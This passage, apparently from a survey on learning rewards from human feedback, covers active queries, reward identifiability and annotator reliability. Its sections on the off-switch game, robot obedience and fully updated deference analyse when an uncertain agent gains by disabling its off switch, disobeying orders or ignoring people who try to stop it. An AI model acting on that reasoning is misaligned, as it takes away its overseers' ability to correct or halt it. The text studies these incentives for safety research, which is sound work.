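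Calculating the exact value of a series of questions quickly becomes impractical, and judging only the next question makes an agent stop too early, as with the delivery robot at 10%. Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut. The agent estimates how many observations m it would need to change its mind about the best option, and pays only if

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current best option now)

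where α sets how willing it is to ask. With a belief of 10%, the delivery robot would need two answers to change its mind, and it expects to lose 0.2 per delivery by committing to the fast run. If α is 1 and each answer costs 10, it should start asking if it has more than 100 deliveries left. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, the shortcut never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it coped better with different costs, partly because some of the others ignored the cost altogether.

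In tasks with several steps, some rewards are never worth asking about. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing its reward cannot affect any move. The agent can learn how its environment works without asking questions, and should sometimes do that first to find out which rewards matter. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to planning in which the agent's current beliefs are part of the state. An agent that plans this way can consider what it would do after each possible answer, including whether to ask again.

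### Letting a person stop the agent

An agent can also ask a person for permission. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is not certain what that is. The robot can act at once, which amounts to disabling its off switch; switch itself off; or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to stop it.

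If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. The person lets the action go ahead if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the robot benefits from the person's knowledge. The robot expects to gain by waiting as long as it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks the person might make a mistake, it does better to disable its off switch.

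Suppose the delivery robot announces that it will take the fast run, and the person can press a switch to make it take the slow run instead. If the robot's belief is 20% and the person never errs, waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.40, the same as full knowledge. If the person decides according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, waiting is worth 0.14, the same as the preference query. Both calculations measure how much the person's choice improves the robot's choice.

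The robot can ignore the answer to a query but not the switch. Leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can therefore never be worth less than zero. The table compares the query and the switch, using the same noisy person for both.

| Belief that closeness matters | What the robot would do unasked | Value of an answer it may ignore | Value of leaving the decision to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
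| 5% | Go fast | 0 | −0.17 |
| 10% | Go fast | 0 | −0.07 |
| 20% | Go fast | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 33% | Either | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 50% | Go slowly | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | Go slowly | 0 | −0.04 |

At 10%, the robot sees no point in asking a single question, but it has a reason to disable the switch, because it expects to lose more from the person stopping good runs by mistake than it gains from the person stopping bad ones.

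When the robot's belief about the value U of its action is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to wait is

σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random. If the person's decision doesn't depend on the value of the action, the first term is zero, leaving only the second.

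A robot should not always let a person overrule it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but was less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

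### Orders from people who make mistakes

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is fixed at the start. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens as a robot learns from the person's orders. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it now estimates the person really wants.

A robot that always obeys repeats every human mistake. If closeness matters, a person with β = 1 orders the slow run 88% of the time, so an obedient delivery robot gets an average reward of 1.76. A robot that has learned that closeness matters could get 2.00 by ignoring the other 12% of orders. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, a robot that acts on the average of its belief never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better whenever it has reason to disobey. Over time,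 it ends up following only the orders that are best.

This depends on the robot's list of features. In simulations with ten features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but still did better than an obedient robot. Including a feature that may not matter is therefore safer than leaving one out.

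Milli and colleagues also describe a check for missing features, using a robot that estimates the reward by maximum likelihood, without any prior belief. After a single order, such a robot should almost always agree with it, because some set of weights will usually make that order the best one. The robot first obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations) and works out, for each order, what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, no weights on its features can explain the orders, so it keeps obeying. Robots with missing features earned more when they used this check, and robots with a complete list of features did no worse.

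The check can miss a gap if the orders still look sensible given the features the robot has. It also depends on the person erring in the way the model predicts. Milli and colleagues found that misjudging how consistent the person is doesn't change how the maximum-likelihood robot acts, but it can change how the theoretically optimal robot acts. People also make systematic mistakes, which neither robot is designed to recognise.

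### An agent that thinks it has learned enough

These results belong to a wider approach called assistance games, in which an agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares this to telling an AI system to pursue a goal written in a sealed envelope. The system guesses that the goal is to make paperclips. When people tell it that it is wrong, it has a reason to stop, because they know more than it does about what is in the envelope.

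The main objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that this reason disappears once the agent has learned all it can from people. Someone who then tries to stop it adds no information, and the agent treats the attempt as a mistake. This does no harm if the agent has learned the right goal. But if it started with the wrong candidate goals or the wrong model of human error, it can become confident in the wrong goal, which is when people most need to stop it.

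The problem may also appear before the agent has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result assumes the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. At a belief of 20%, the delivery robot expects 1.74 if it leaves the decision to a person with β = 1. If it could disable the switch and learn the truth by watching people, it would expect 2.00, so it would do this whenever watching lowered that figure by less than 0.26.

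The agent defers to people because it thinks that their decisions carry information about the goal, and if they do, it can learn from watching them. Making the agent believe that it can learn nothing this way does not help, because it would then have no reason to defer.

Defenders of the approach reply that the fault lies in the agent's starting beliefs, not in its uncertainty. If the true goal is among its candidates and it learns correctly, it will stop deferring only when it can serve people better by acting on its own. This is a fair point about an ideal agent, but nobody knows how to write down starting beliefs that are sure to include what people want and a correct account of the mistakes people make. People want to be able to stop an agent because they may have got these beliefs wrong, and the agent's uncertainty doesn't protect against an error it can't represent.

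A more modest reply is that agents may still have much to learn. While they do, they have reason to listen, and researchers can use the time to improve their models of how people choose. This supports uncertainty as a temporary safeguard, but the table above shows that the safeguard can fail early, since the delivery robot has a reason to disable its switch at 10%, long before it is certain.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the same limited conclusion. In its game, a person signals their preferences to a robot, which estimates how much they value each outcome and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, uncertainty about their preferences is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone. The paper's practical advice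 is to avoid building agents on models that give a single estimate of people's preferences with no measure of uncertainty. The game has only one exchange, so the case that matters most for the objection, where the robot keeps learning over many exchanges, remains future work.

Until there is a better answer, the agent's own estimate should not be the only basis for deciding whether to ask a question. A designer who suspects that people mind closeness can schedule comparisons between fast and slow runs even if the robot assigns them no value. The designer can also build the switch to work regardless of the robot's beliefs.

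## What would unlimited answers from a consistent person leave open?

Suppose the delivery robot could ask one person unlimited questions. The person never gets tired or changes their mind, and makes only the mistakes that the robot's model of answers already allows for. Even then, several different rewards could fit every answer, and more questions of the same kind would not help the robot choose between them.

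A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to differences that do not matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for which differences matter. Let f(R) be the answers that a person with reward R would give, and let g(R) be whatever the agent wants to work out from the reward, usually the best policy. The answers are sufficient if, for any two rewards,

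f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Ambiguity does harm only if two rewards that fit the same answers lead to different behaviour. If one reward is double the other, the same policy is best under both, and the agent can use either.

### Potential shaping

Doubling is one harmless change. Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is another. It attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ by action a:

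R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward here can depend on where a step ends as well as where it starts. Suppose a lift has a potential of 5, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Entering the lift adds 4.5 to the robot's reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. If the robot leaves on the next step, discounting reduces that 5 to 4.5, and the two changes cancel. If the robot stays in the lift forever, it loses 0.5 at every step, and the discounted losses also add up to 4.5.

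Over an infinite run, shaping with a potential Φ changes the return by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot's actions don't affect this amount, so the best policy stays the same. Over a fragment of n steps, the change is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which also depends on the state where the fragment ends. Comparing fragments can therefore reveal potentials that comparing infinite runs cannot.

### What each kind of answer determines

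Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and runs that never end. Noisy answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, and the person answers every possible question as often as necessary. In the table, c is any positive number, and Φ has the same value at every state where a run can start.

| Answers | Rewards that fit equally well | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
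|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | R₂ = R₁ on every step that can happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every step the agent can reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least R₂ = cR₁ on every step that can happen; in some environments, any reward that keeps the steps in the same order and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least R₂ = cR₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every step the agent can reach, and possibly more | Not always |
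| Noiseless choices between gambles on whole runs | R₂ = cR₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every step the agent can reach | Yes |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the most because the person may compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The log odds that they choose the step are then β times its reward, so the agent can calculate the reward for each step. If the agent did not know β, it could not tell whether high log odds came from a large reward or a consistent person. The scale of the rewards would then also remain unknown, but the best policy does not depend on that scale.

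In a gamble, each option is a set of runs with a probability attached to each, and the person picks the option with the higher expected return. Whatever these choices leave open is harmless in the environment where the agent learned. Noiseless comparisons between single runs, however, can leave open something that matters, so a person who never makes a mistake is not necessarily the better teacher.

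### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

Suppose the delivery robot can leave a parcel with a neighbour or take it to the recipient's door. At the door, there is an even chance that the recipient is in, which is the best outcome, or that nobody is in and the parcel goes back to the depot, which is the worst. Leaving it with the neighbour is between the two.

| | If the neighbour is a poor substitute | If the neighbour is nearly as good |
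|---|---|---|
| Recipient takes the parcel | 10 | 10 |
| Neighbour takes the parcel | 1 | 9 |
| Parcel goes back to the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Expected return of trying the door | 5 | 5 |
| Better choice | Try the door | Leave it with the neighbour |

A person who never makes a mistake ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so their answers can't settle whether the robot should try the door, however many times it asks about each pair. If it makes the wrong choice, it loses 4 per delivery on average.

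The order of the outcomes is ordinal information. The robot also needs cardinal information, which is how much better one outcome is than another. It could ask whether the person would rather have the neighbour take the parcel for certain or accept an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. By varying the odds, it could find the point at which the person has no preference. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, that point is a 10% chance of the best outcome when the neighbour taking the parcel is worth 1, and a 90% chance when it is worth 9.

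Noiseless comparisons can sometimes supply the same information, because returns add up over a run. If one run can contain two deliveries, the person can compare a success followed by a failure with two parcels left at the neighbour's. Ignoring the discount, the first run is worth 10 and the second is worth either 2 or 18, so the robot can work out from the answer what to do. The ambiguity of noiseless comparisons therefore depends on the environment. The order of the outcomes is also enough when nothing depends on chance. If the robot could see whether the recipient was in, it would only have to pick the best available outcome.

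### How a person's mistakes can help

Now suppose the person makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. If the neighbour is worth 9, the person will wrongly prefer the neighbour to the recipient 27% of the time. If the neighbour is worth 1, they will do so about once in 8,100 answers. The robot can work out the gap in value between the two from how often the person makes this mistake, so noisy answers give it cardinal information that perfect answers would not.

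In practice, the robot would have to repeat one question tens of thousands of times to measure a gap of 9 directly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain a single answer for each pair of responses, which gives almost no information about how often the person would choose the other way. A reward model has to estimate that frequency from answers about similar pairs.

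The method also depends on the exact form of the noise. If the person picked the wrong outcome 10% of the time whatever the gap, every frequency would be 90% and the robot would again learn only the order. It would do worse still if the mistakes followed a different formula from the one it assumed. Suppose the person prefers A to B with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)),

where u is the true value of each outcome. The log odds are then ln u(A) − ln u(B), so a robot that uses the standard formula will learn the logarithm of each value instead of the value itself. With true values of 10, 4 and 1, it learns 2.30, 1.39 and 0. Trying the door is really worth 5.5 on average, more than the 4 for leaving the parcel with the neighbour. By the robot's values, trying the door is worth only 1.15 and the neighbour 1.39, so it chooses the neighbour.

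More answers would make this robot more certain of the wrong values. Checking its predictions would not reveal the error, because the wrong formula with the wrong values predicts every comparison of two outcomes correctly. Only a different kind of question, such as one about a gamble, could reveal it.

Whitfill and Slocum add that how often people choose an option may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Almost everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so a model that measures importance by frequency will assign the two improvements about the same value. Such a model can also undervalue an important improvement, because people sometimes answer inconsistently when they fail to notice the difference.

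### One model for many prompts

Training a language model raises the same problem as a coin toss, because a change to the model usually improves some responses and worsens others. Whether the change is worth making depends on the size of each effect. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO, the loss fell overall but ended higher than it started on 27% of prompts.

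Their short proof shows that ordinal answers cannot settle such trade-offs. Suppose two developers must each choose between two models, one of which responds better to a medical prompt and the other to a request for a poem. The developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical prompt and the other about the poem. They would give identical answers whenever they compared two responses to the same prompt. Any training method using only those answers would have to pick the same model for both developers, and that model would be wrong for one of them. Each developer has a single, consistent set of preferences, so the difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed.

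Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how much a model can lose in this way. They picture a language model as a set S₀ of strategies learned in its original training, such as answering directly or going back to check for mistakes. Training on preferences changes only which strategy the model uses for which prompts. They then prove that, for any such model and any training method, there is some set of human values for which

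(best average value available) / (average value achieved) ≥ constant × √|S₀|

where |S₀| is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, the best available model could be about ten times as good as the one produced, apart from the constant.

The theorem holds even with unlimited, error-free answers about every pair of strategies on every prompt. It also holds if all values lie between 0 and 1 and the strategies' values add up to 1 on each prompt. However, it requires far more prompts than strategies, and far more prompts than categories the model can sort them into. If the model could recognise each prompt, it could pick the best response from the order alone. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that no method is safe for every set of values, but not how much a typical model loses.

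In a failure case adapted from one in the paper, a model can't tell three prompts apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

The careful strategy has the highest total value but is not the best on any prompt. Earlier research found that standard RLHF in effect counts how many rivals each strategy beats across the prompts, a voting rule known as the Borda count, so RLHF would choose the direct strategy. The prompts act as the voters, and the best strategy differs between them even though the person has only one set of values.

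Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is one reason training on preferences has improved reasoning less than instruction-following. They took 50 problems, mostly in mathematics and logic, and for each selected two correct answers, only one of which went back over earlier steps. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, judged the pairs in place of a person and usually preferred the answer that did not go back. That preference may be sensible for any one pair, since both answers were right and the direct one was shorter. Checking helps on other problems, where the direct approach fails, and a simple comparison doesn't show how much it helps. The experiment measured the judge's choices, not the effect of training on them, so it supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

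Noise in the answers does not necessarily remove the limit. If the log odds follow the difference in value, as in the usual formula, the answers contain enough information. But under the formula u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to |S₀| itself if the values on each prompt don't have to add up to 1. Multiplying every value on one prompt by ten leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, so even a developer who knew the formula could not learn from the answers which prompts matter most.

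### When the robot moves to another building

If an agent learns its reward in one environment and uses it in another, ambiguity that was harmless in the first can become a serious problem.

Suppose a building has a ramp on which the robot slips 10% of the time. People give a safe crossing a reward of 1 and a slip a reward of −10, so using the ramp is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 on average. A reward of −1 for a safe crossing and +8 for a slip has the same average. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, so an agent that learns only from which actions an expert chooses cannot tell them apart. If the robot then moves to a building where it slips half the time, using the ramp is worth −4.5 under people's actual reward. Under the other reward it is worth +3.5, so a robot that learned that reward may seek out chances to slip.

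Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any choice of numbers L(s, a), one for each action in each state, some reward fits the original data as well as the true one does and has an average of exactly L(s, a) in the new environment for every action whose effects have changed. Without further assumptions, the learned reward could therefore lead to any behavior there. The theorem covers any data that can be calculated from the expected return of each action, which includes most models of expert demonstrations. It relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends, and this kind of ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

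Comparisons of recorded runs do not have this weakness, because the person can see whether the robot slipped. They will usually choose a run without a slip over a run with one, and these answers rule out a reward that favours slipping. Noisy comparisons of whole runs leave open only potential shaping and the rewards of steps that the robot could not reach. Shaping does no harm in the new building either, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

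The steps the robot could not reach can still cause trouble in a new building, as missing features did when a designer chose between rewards. If the first building had no stairs, the answers would fit any reward for using them, and a neural network's estimate of that reward would not come from anything a person said about stairs. The designer has to collect new comparisons for such places, either in the new building or in a simulation of it.

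### People who judge decisions instead of totals

The results so far assume that people judge a run by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge it by segment regret instead, the shortfall from the best available behaviour on which one of PBRR's guarantees relied:

segment regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

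V*(s) is the expected return of behaving as well as possible from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a there and behaving as well as possible afterwards. In the model, the log odds of preferring A to B equal the regret of B minus the regret of A.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and a person compares two clips of two steps each. In the first, the robot heads for the goal, and in the second, it moves directly away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a person who judged by total reward would choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to return to where it started. A person who judged by regret would choose the first clip 98% of the time.

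Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind always determine the best policies. A segment has zero regret if it contains only best actions, and positive regret otherwise. The segments people rank highest are therefore exactly those with only best actions, and together they show which actions are best in each state. Any reward that reproduces all the answers must lead to the same best actions and policies. The proof holds with or without noise and for any formula, as long as people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and choose evenly between segments of equal regret.

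Comparing totals can fail this test even when the answers are noisy. If a person only compares clips of equal length, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount and changes no answer. In a task that ends at a goal, a reward of −1 per step becomes +1, and the best policy changes from reaching the goal to avoiding it. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, people also compare fragments of different lengths, which reveals the added constant, but most training uses equal lengths. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from totals in grid worlds that end at a goal, the results were catastrophically poor until they added a workaround. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem in their robot tasks by letting episodes continue after a fall.

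If the person judged by regret, the robot could also learn from one plain comparison whether to try the door or leave the parcel with the neighbour. If leaving it with the neighbour is worth only 1, trying the door is the right decision, and the person would prefer a failed attempt at the door to leaving the parcel with the neighbour. But they can answer this way only if they already know the odds and have worked out the best decision, which may be too much to ask in an unfamiliar task.

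Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people better by collecting preferences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared clips of an agent making deliveries on a grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for running into a sheep, with smaller rewards and penalties for coins, roadblocks and types of road. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, the team had trained the workers for the task, and nothing on the grid happened by chance. The data therefore support the idea that people consider where a clip is leading, but they cannot show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly.

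### Ways to supply what is missing

Many agents need no more information than these answers provide. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the kinds of data they study, including noisy comparisons, are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where the agent learned. But they caution that training methods often stop short of the best policy. When they do, the agent needs a reward that also ranks the lesser policies correctly.

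When knowing the order of outcomes isn't enough, a few cardinal answers may be. For instance, annotators could flag especially bad responses or say how large an improvement is. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a fixed factor however many strategies the model has, while the number of questions about strength grows only as the square of log |S₀|. Another option is to tell annotators to call a tie unless one response is much better, though this suits only tasks where a rough standard of success is enough.

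Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response in a pair with the better one. They collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and the annotators estimated that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. The researchers put each annotator's amounts on a common scale and fitted the reward so that the difference between two responses matched the stated amount. In the most direct test, annotators also chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

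In full training runs, training with the amounts people would pay made little difference to how often the preferred response was favoured, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. When each pair was weighted by its amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, training with amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This fits the theory, since the amounts should shift effort from minor improvements to important ones. But no one actually paid, and the method relies on the assumption that a dollar measures value equally well on every topic.

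It may be easier to ask the person to rate, on a short scale, how strongly they prefer one response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses such ratings in a model where answers are noisier for some prompts than for others. In that model, choices alone determine only the difference in reward divided by the noise for that prompt, so a large difference on a confusing prompt can look the same as a small difference on a clear one.

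They treat each label as a known margin m in units of reward, and the model's score for each comparison is (difference in reward − m) / noise. If these scores are known, they determine the noise unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between two of those numbers. Suppose the person prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the scores don't determine the noise, because assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C produces those margins. If the margins are 1, 1 and 1, the scores do determine it, because no three numbers have those differences. Most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, which can never determine the noise, so the researchers estimate it from features that prompts share.

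With an eight-billion-parameter model, the best version won 68% and 65% of comparisons with standard DPO on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model. This version also corrected for response length, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the labels.

Absolute anchors work differently. Instead of comparing two responses, a judge says whether a single response is above a fixed standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use anchors in a model that gives each response an average reward r and a spread s. Comparisons alone leave this model's overall level open, and they also leave its scale open, because doubling every r and every s changes no prediction. Two standards, τ₁ and τ₂, determine both. If z₁ and z₂ are the positions on a standard normal curve that match how often the response passes each standard, then

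s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

If the standards are set at 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. This calculation still assumes that the noise in judgements follows a normal curve, and that "good" means the same for a poem as for medical advice. Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets where people's preferences diverge, but they took their anchor labels from other reward models and AI judges, so their results don't show whether people can apply the same two standards across thousands of prompts.

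Gambles require no special labels, and in theory they determine everything that matters in the environment where the agent learned. In practice, this works only if someone presents the odds clearly and the person judges the gambles by expected return. A person who dislikes risk itself would make the neighbour look more valuable than they think it is.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity about the reward whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows. Most kinds of data from one environment leave similar ambiguities, so adding a second kind may help less than adding a second environment. If an expert avoids the ramp in a second building where robots often slip, that shows that slipping is bad, which the expert's choices in the first building could not show. For an agent that learns from comparisons, a building with stairs lets people compare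 runs that could not happen in a building without them.

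## How reliable are the answers people give?

Real people disagree with each other and sometimes contradict their own earlier answers, unlike the consistent person with unlimited time assumed for simplicity in the delivery robot example. The order, length or tone of the options can also bias most people's answers in the same direction. This shared bias does more lasting harm than carelessness because asking more people doesn't correct it.

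### How often people agree

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports that early language model projects found agreement of 73–77% about summaries and 63% about helpful and harmless responses, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs from the helpful-and-harmless dataset again, and their choices matched its stored labels only 56% of the time.

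Other recent figures are higher. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of responses. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions fitted its image better and agreed 95% of the time, partly because many of the pairs differed widely in quality. Agreement therefore depends on the pairs as well as the people, so an agent that looks for close pairs will get less agreement than one that picks at random, even if people are just as careful.

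Broukhim and colleagues measured how agreement grows with the number of people. They had 94 people rate responses to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100, with half the groups reading the responses and half hearing them. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves and not from who rated them. For a single rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech, which counts as poor. The average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

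kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

so for text it rises to 0.56 with four people and 0.74 with nine. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good.

Even when people's average answer is reliable, it may not carry over to another setting. People who read the responses and people who heard them favoured the same response on only 53 of 100 prompts, although the two groups agreed more often when there was a clear winner.

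Agreement also depends on what people judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of language-model responses on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form, 0.45 for meaning and 0.47 overall.

Christiano and colleagues found people more consistent when comparing than when scoring, and more recent evidence supports this. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, each annotator's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's when they compared pairs, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time. When scoring, one annotator gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of the items and another to 81%. Comparing pairs did not entirely remove such differences, as some annotators never called a tie and others called one for up to a quarter of the pairs.

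### Agreeing with one's own earlier answer

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot responses, then asked ten of them to repeat the task three days later without seeing their first choices. When they had called a response "slightly better", their answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. With β = 1, a person would repeat their choice 96% of the time if the returns differed by 4, but only 61% of the time if they differed by 1.

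Some inconsistency is harder to explain this way. Public datasets seldom include one person's answers to the same question twice, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two of them for near-repeats in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one dataset, PRISM, people rated their own conversations with chatbots out of 100. The same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-repeats. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

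The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts that mean the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people sometimes have no preference, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Both datasets also contain scores, and a 15-point shift in a score doesn't always change which of two responses the person would choose.

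### Order, length and tone

Broukhim and colleagues showed people two responses one after the other, and people rated the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), however, found no bias towards either position. Order is one of the easier effects to deal with, because a team can randomise the order so that it favours neither response on average.

Broukhim and colleagues' participants also rated longer responses higher, especially in text. This is less clearly a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what someone needs. But training can amplify a preference for length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) suggests that people's preference for longer English responses passed into a reward model, and then into the language model trained with it. That language model also used many more headers, bold phrases and lists. *WorldPM* (2025) reports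 that length has more influence than such formatting.

There is little evidence on the effect of formatting itself. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people, including the first author, each compared 30 pairs. They chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which could easily be chance. Four of the five AI judges chose it more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points.

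Researchers can recognise a bias more easily when they change only the presentation or have experts check the content. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labelling an AI-written literary passage as human-written raised the share of readers who chose it from 48% to 62%. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had experts check the answers and found that crowd workers overlooked more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive.

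People may also reward a response for agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for this in three public datasets and found a weaker effect than accounts of flattery usually suggest. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Fatigue, time and expertise

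*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at the start and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches. For two of them, runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement fell most steeply. This looks like people labelling without paying attention, though three annotators provide only weak evidence.

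Short sessions seem safer. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, participants became faster over 20 pairs, but their ratings did not drift. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but neither team varied how long people had to answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check whether changes in a person's state during the work bias their labels, but does not measure the size of any such bias.

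Answers are more reliable when people have real expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for a group of local students with relevant training.

Lack of training can also skew people's answers in one direction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts on 21 aspects of empathy. Their median agreement was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21.

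Experts do not always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that specialists judging the safety of mental-health chatbots disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Pyatkin likewise argues in *The Limits of Preferences* that annotators often disagree without anyone having made a mistake, because they hold different views.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

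Suppose each person who compares two of the delivery robot's runs is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With n people, where n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

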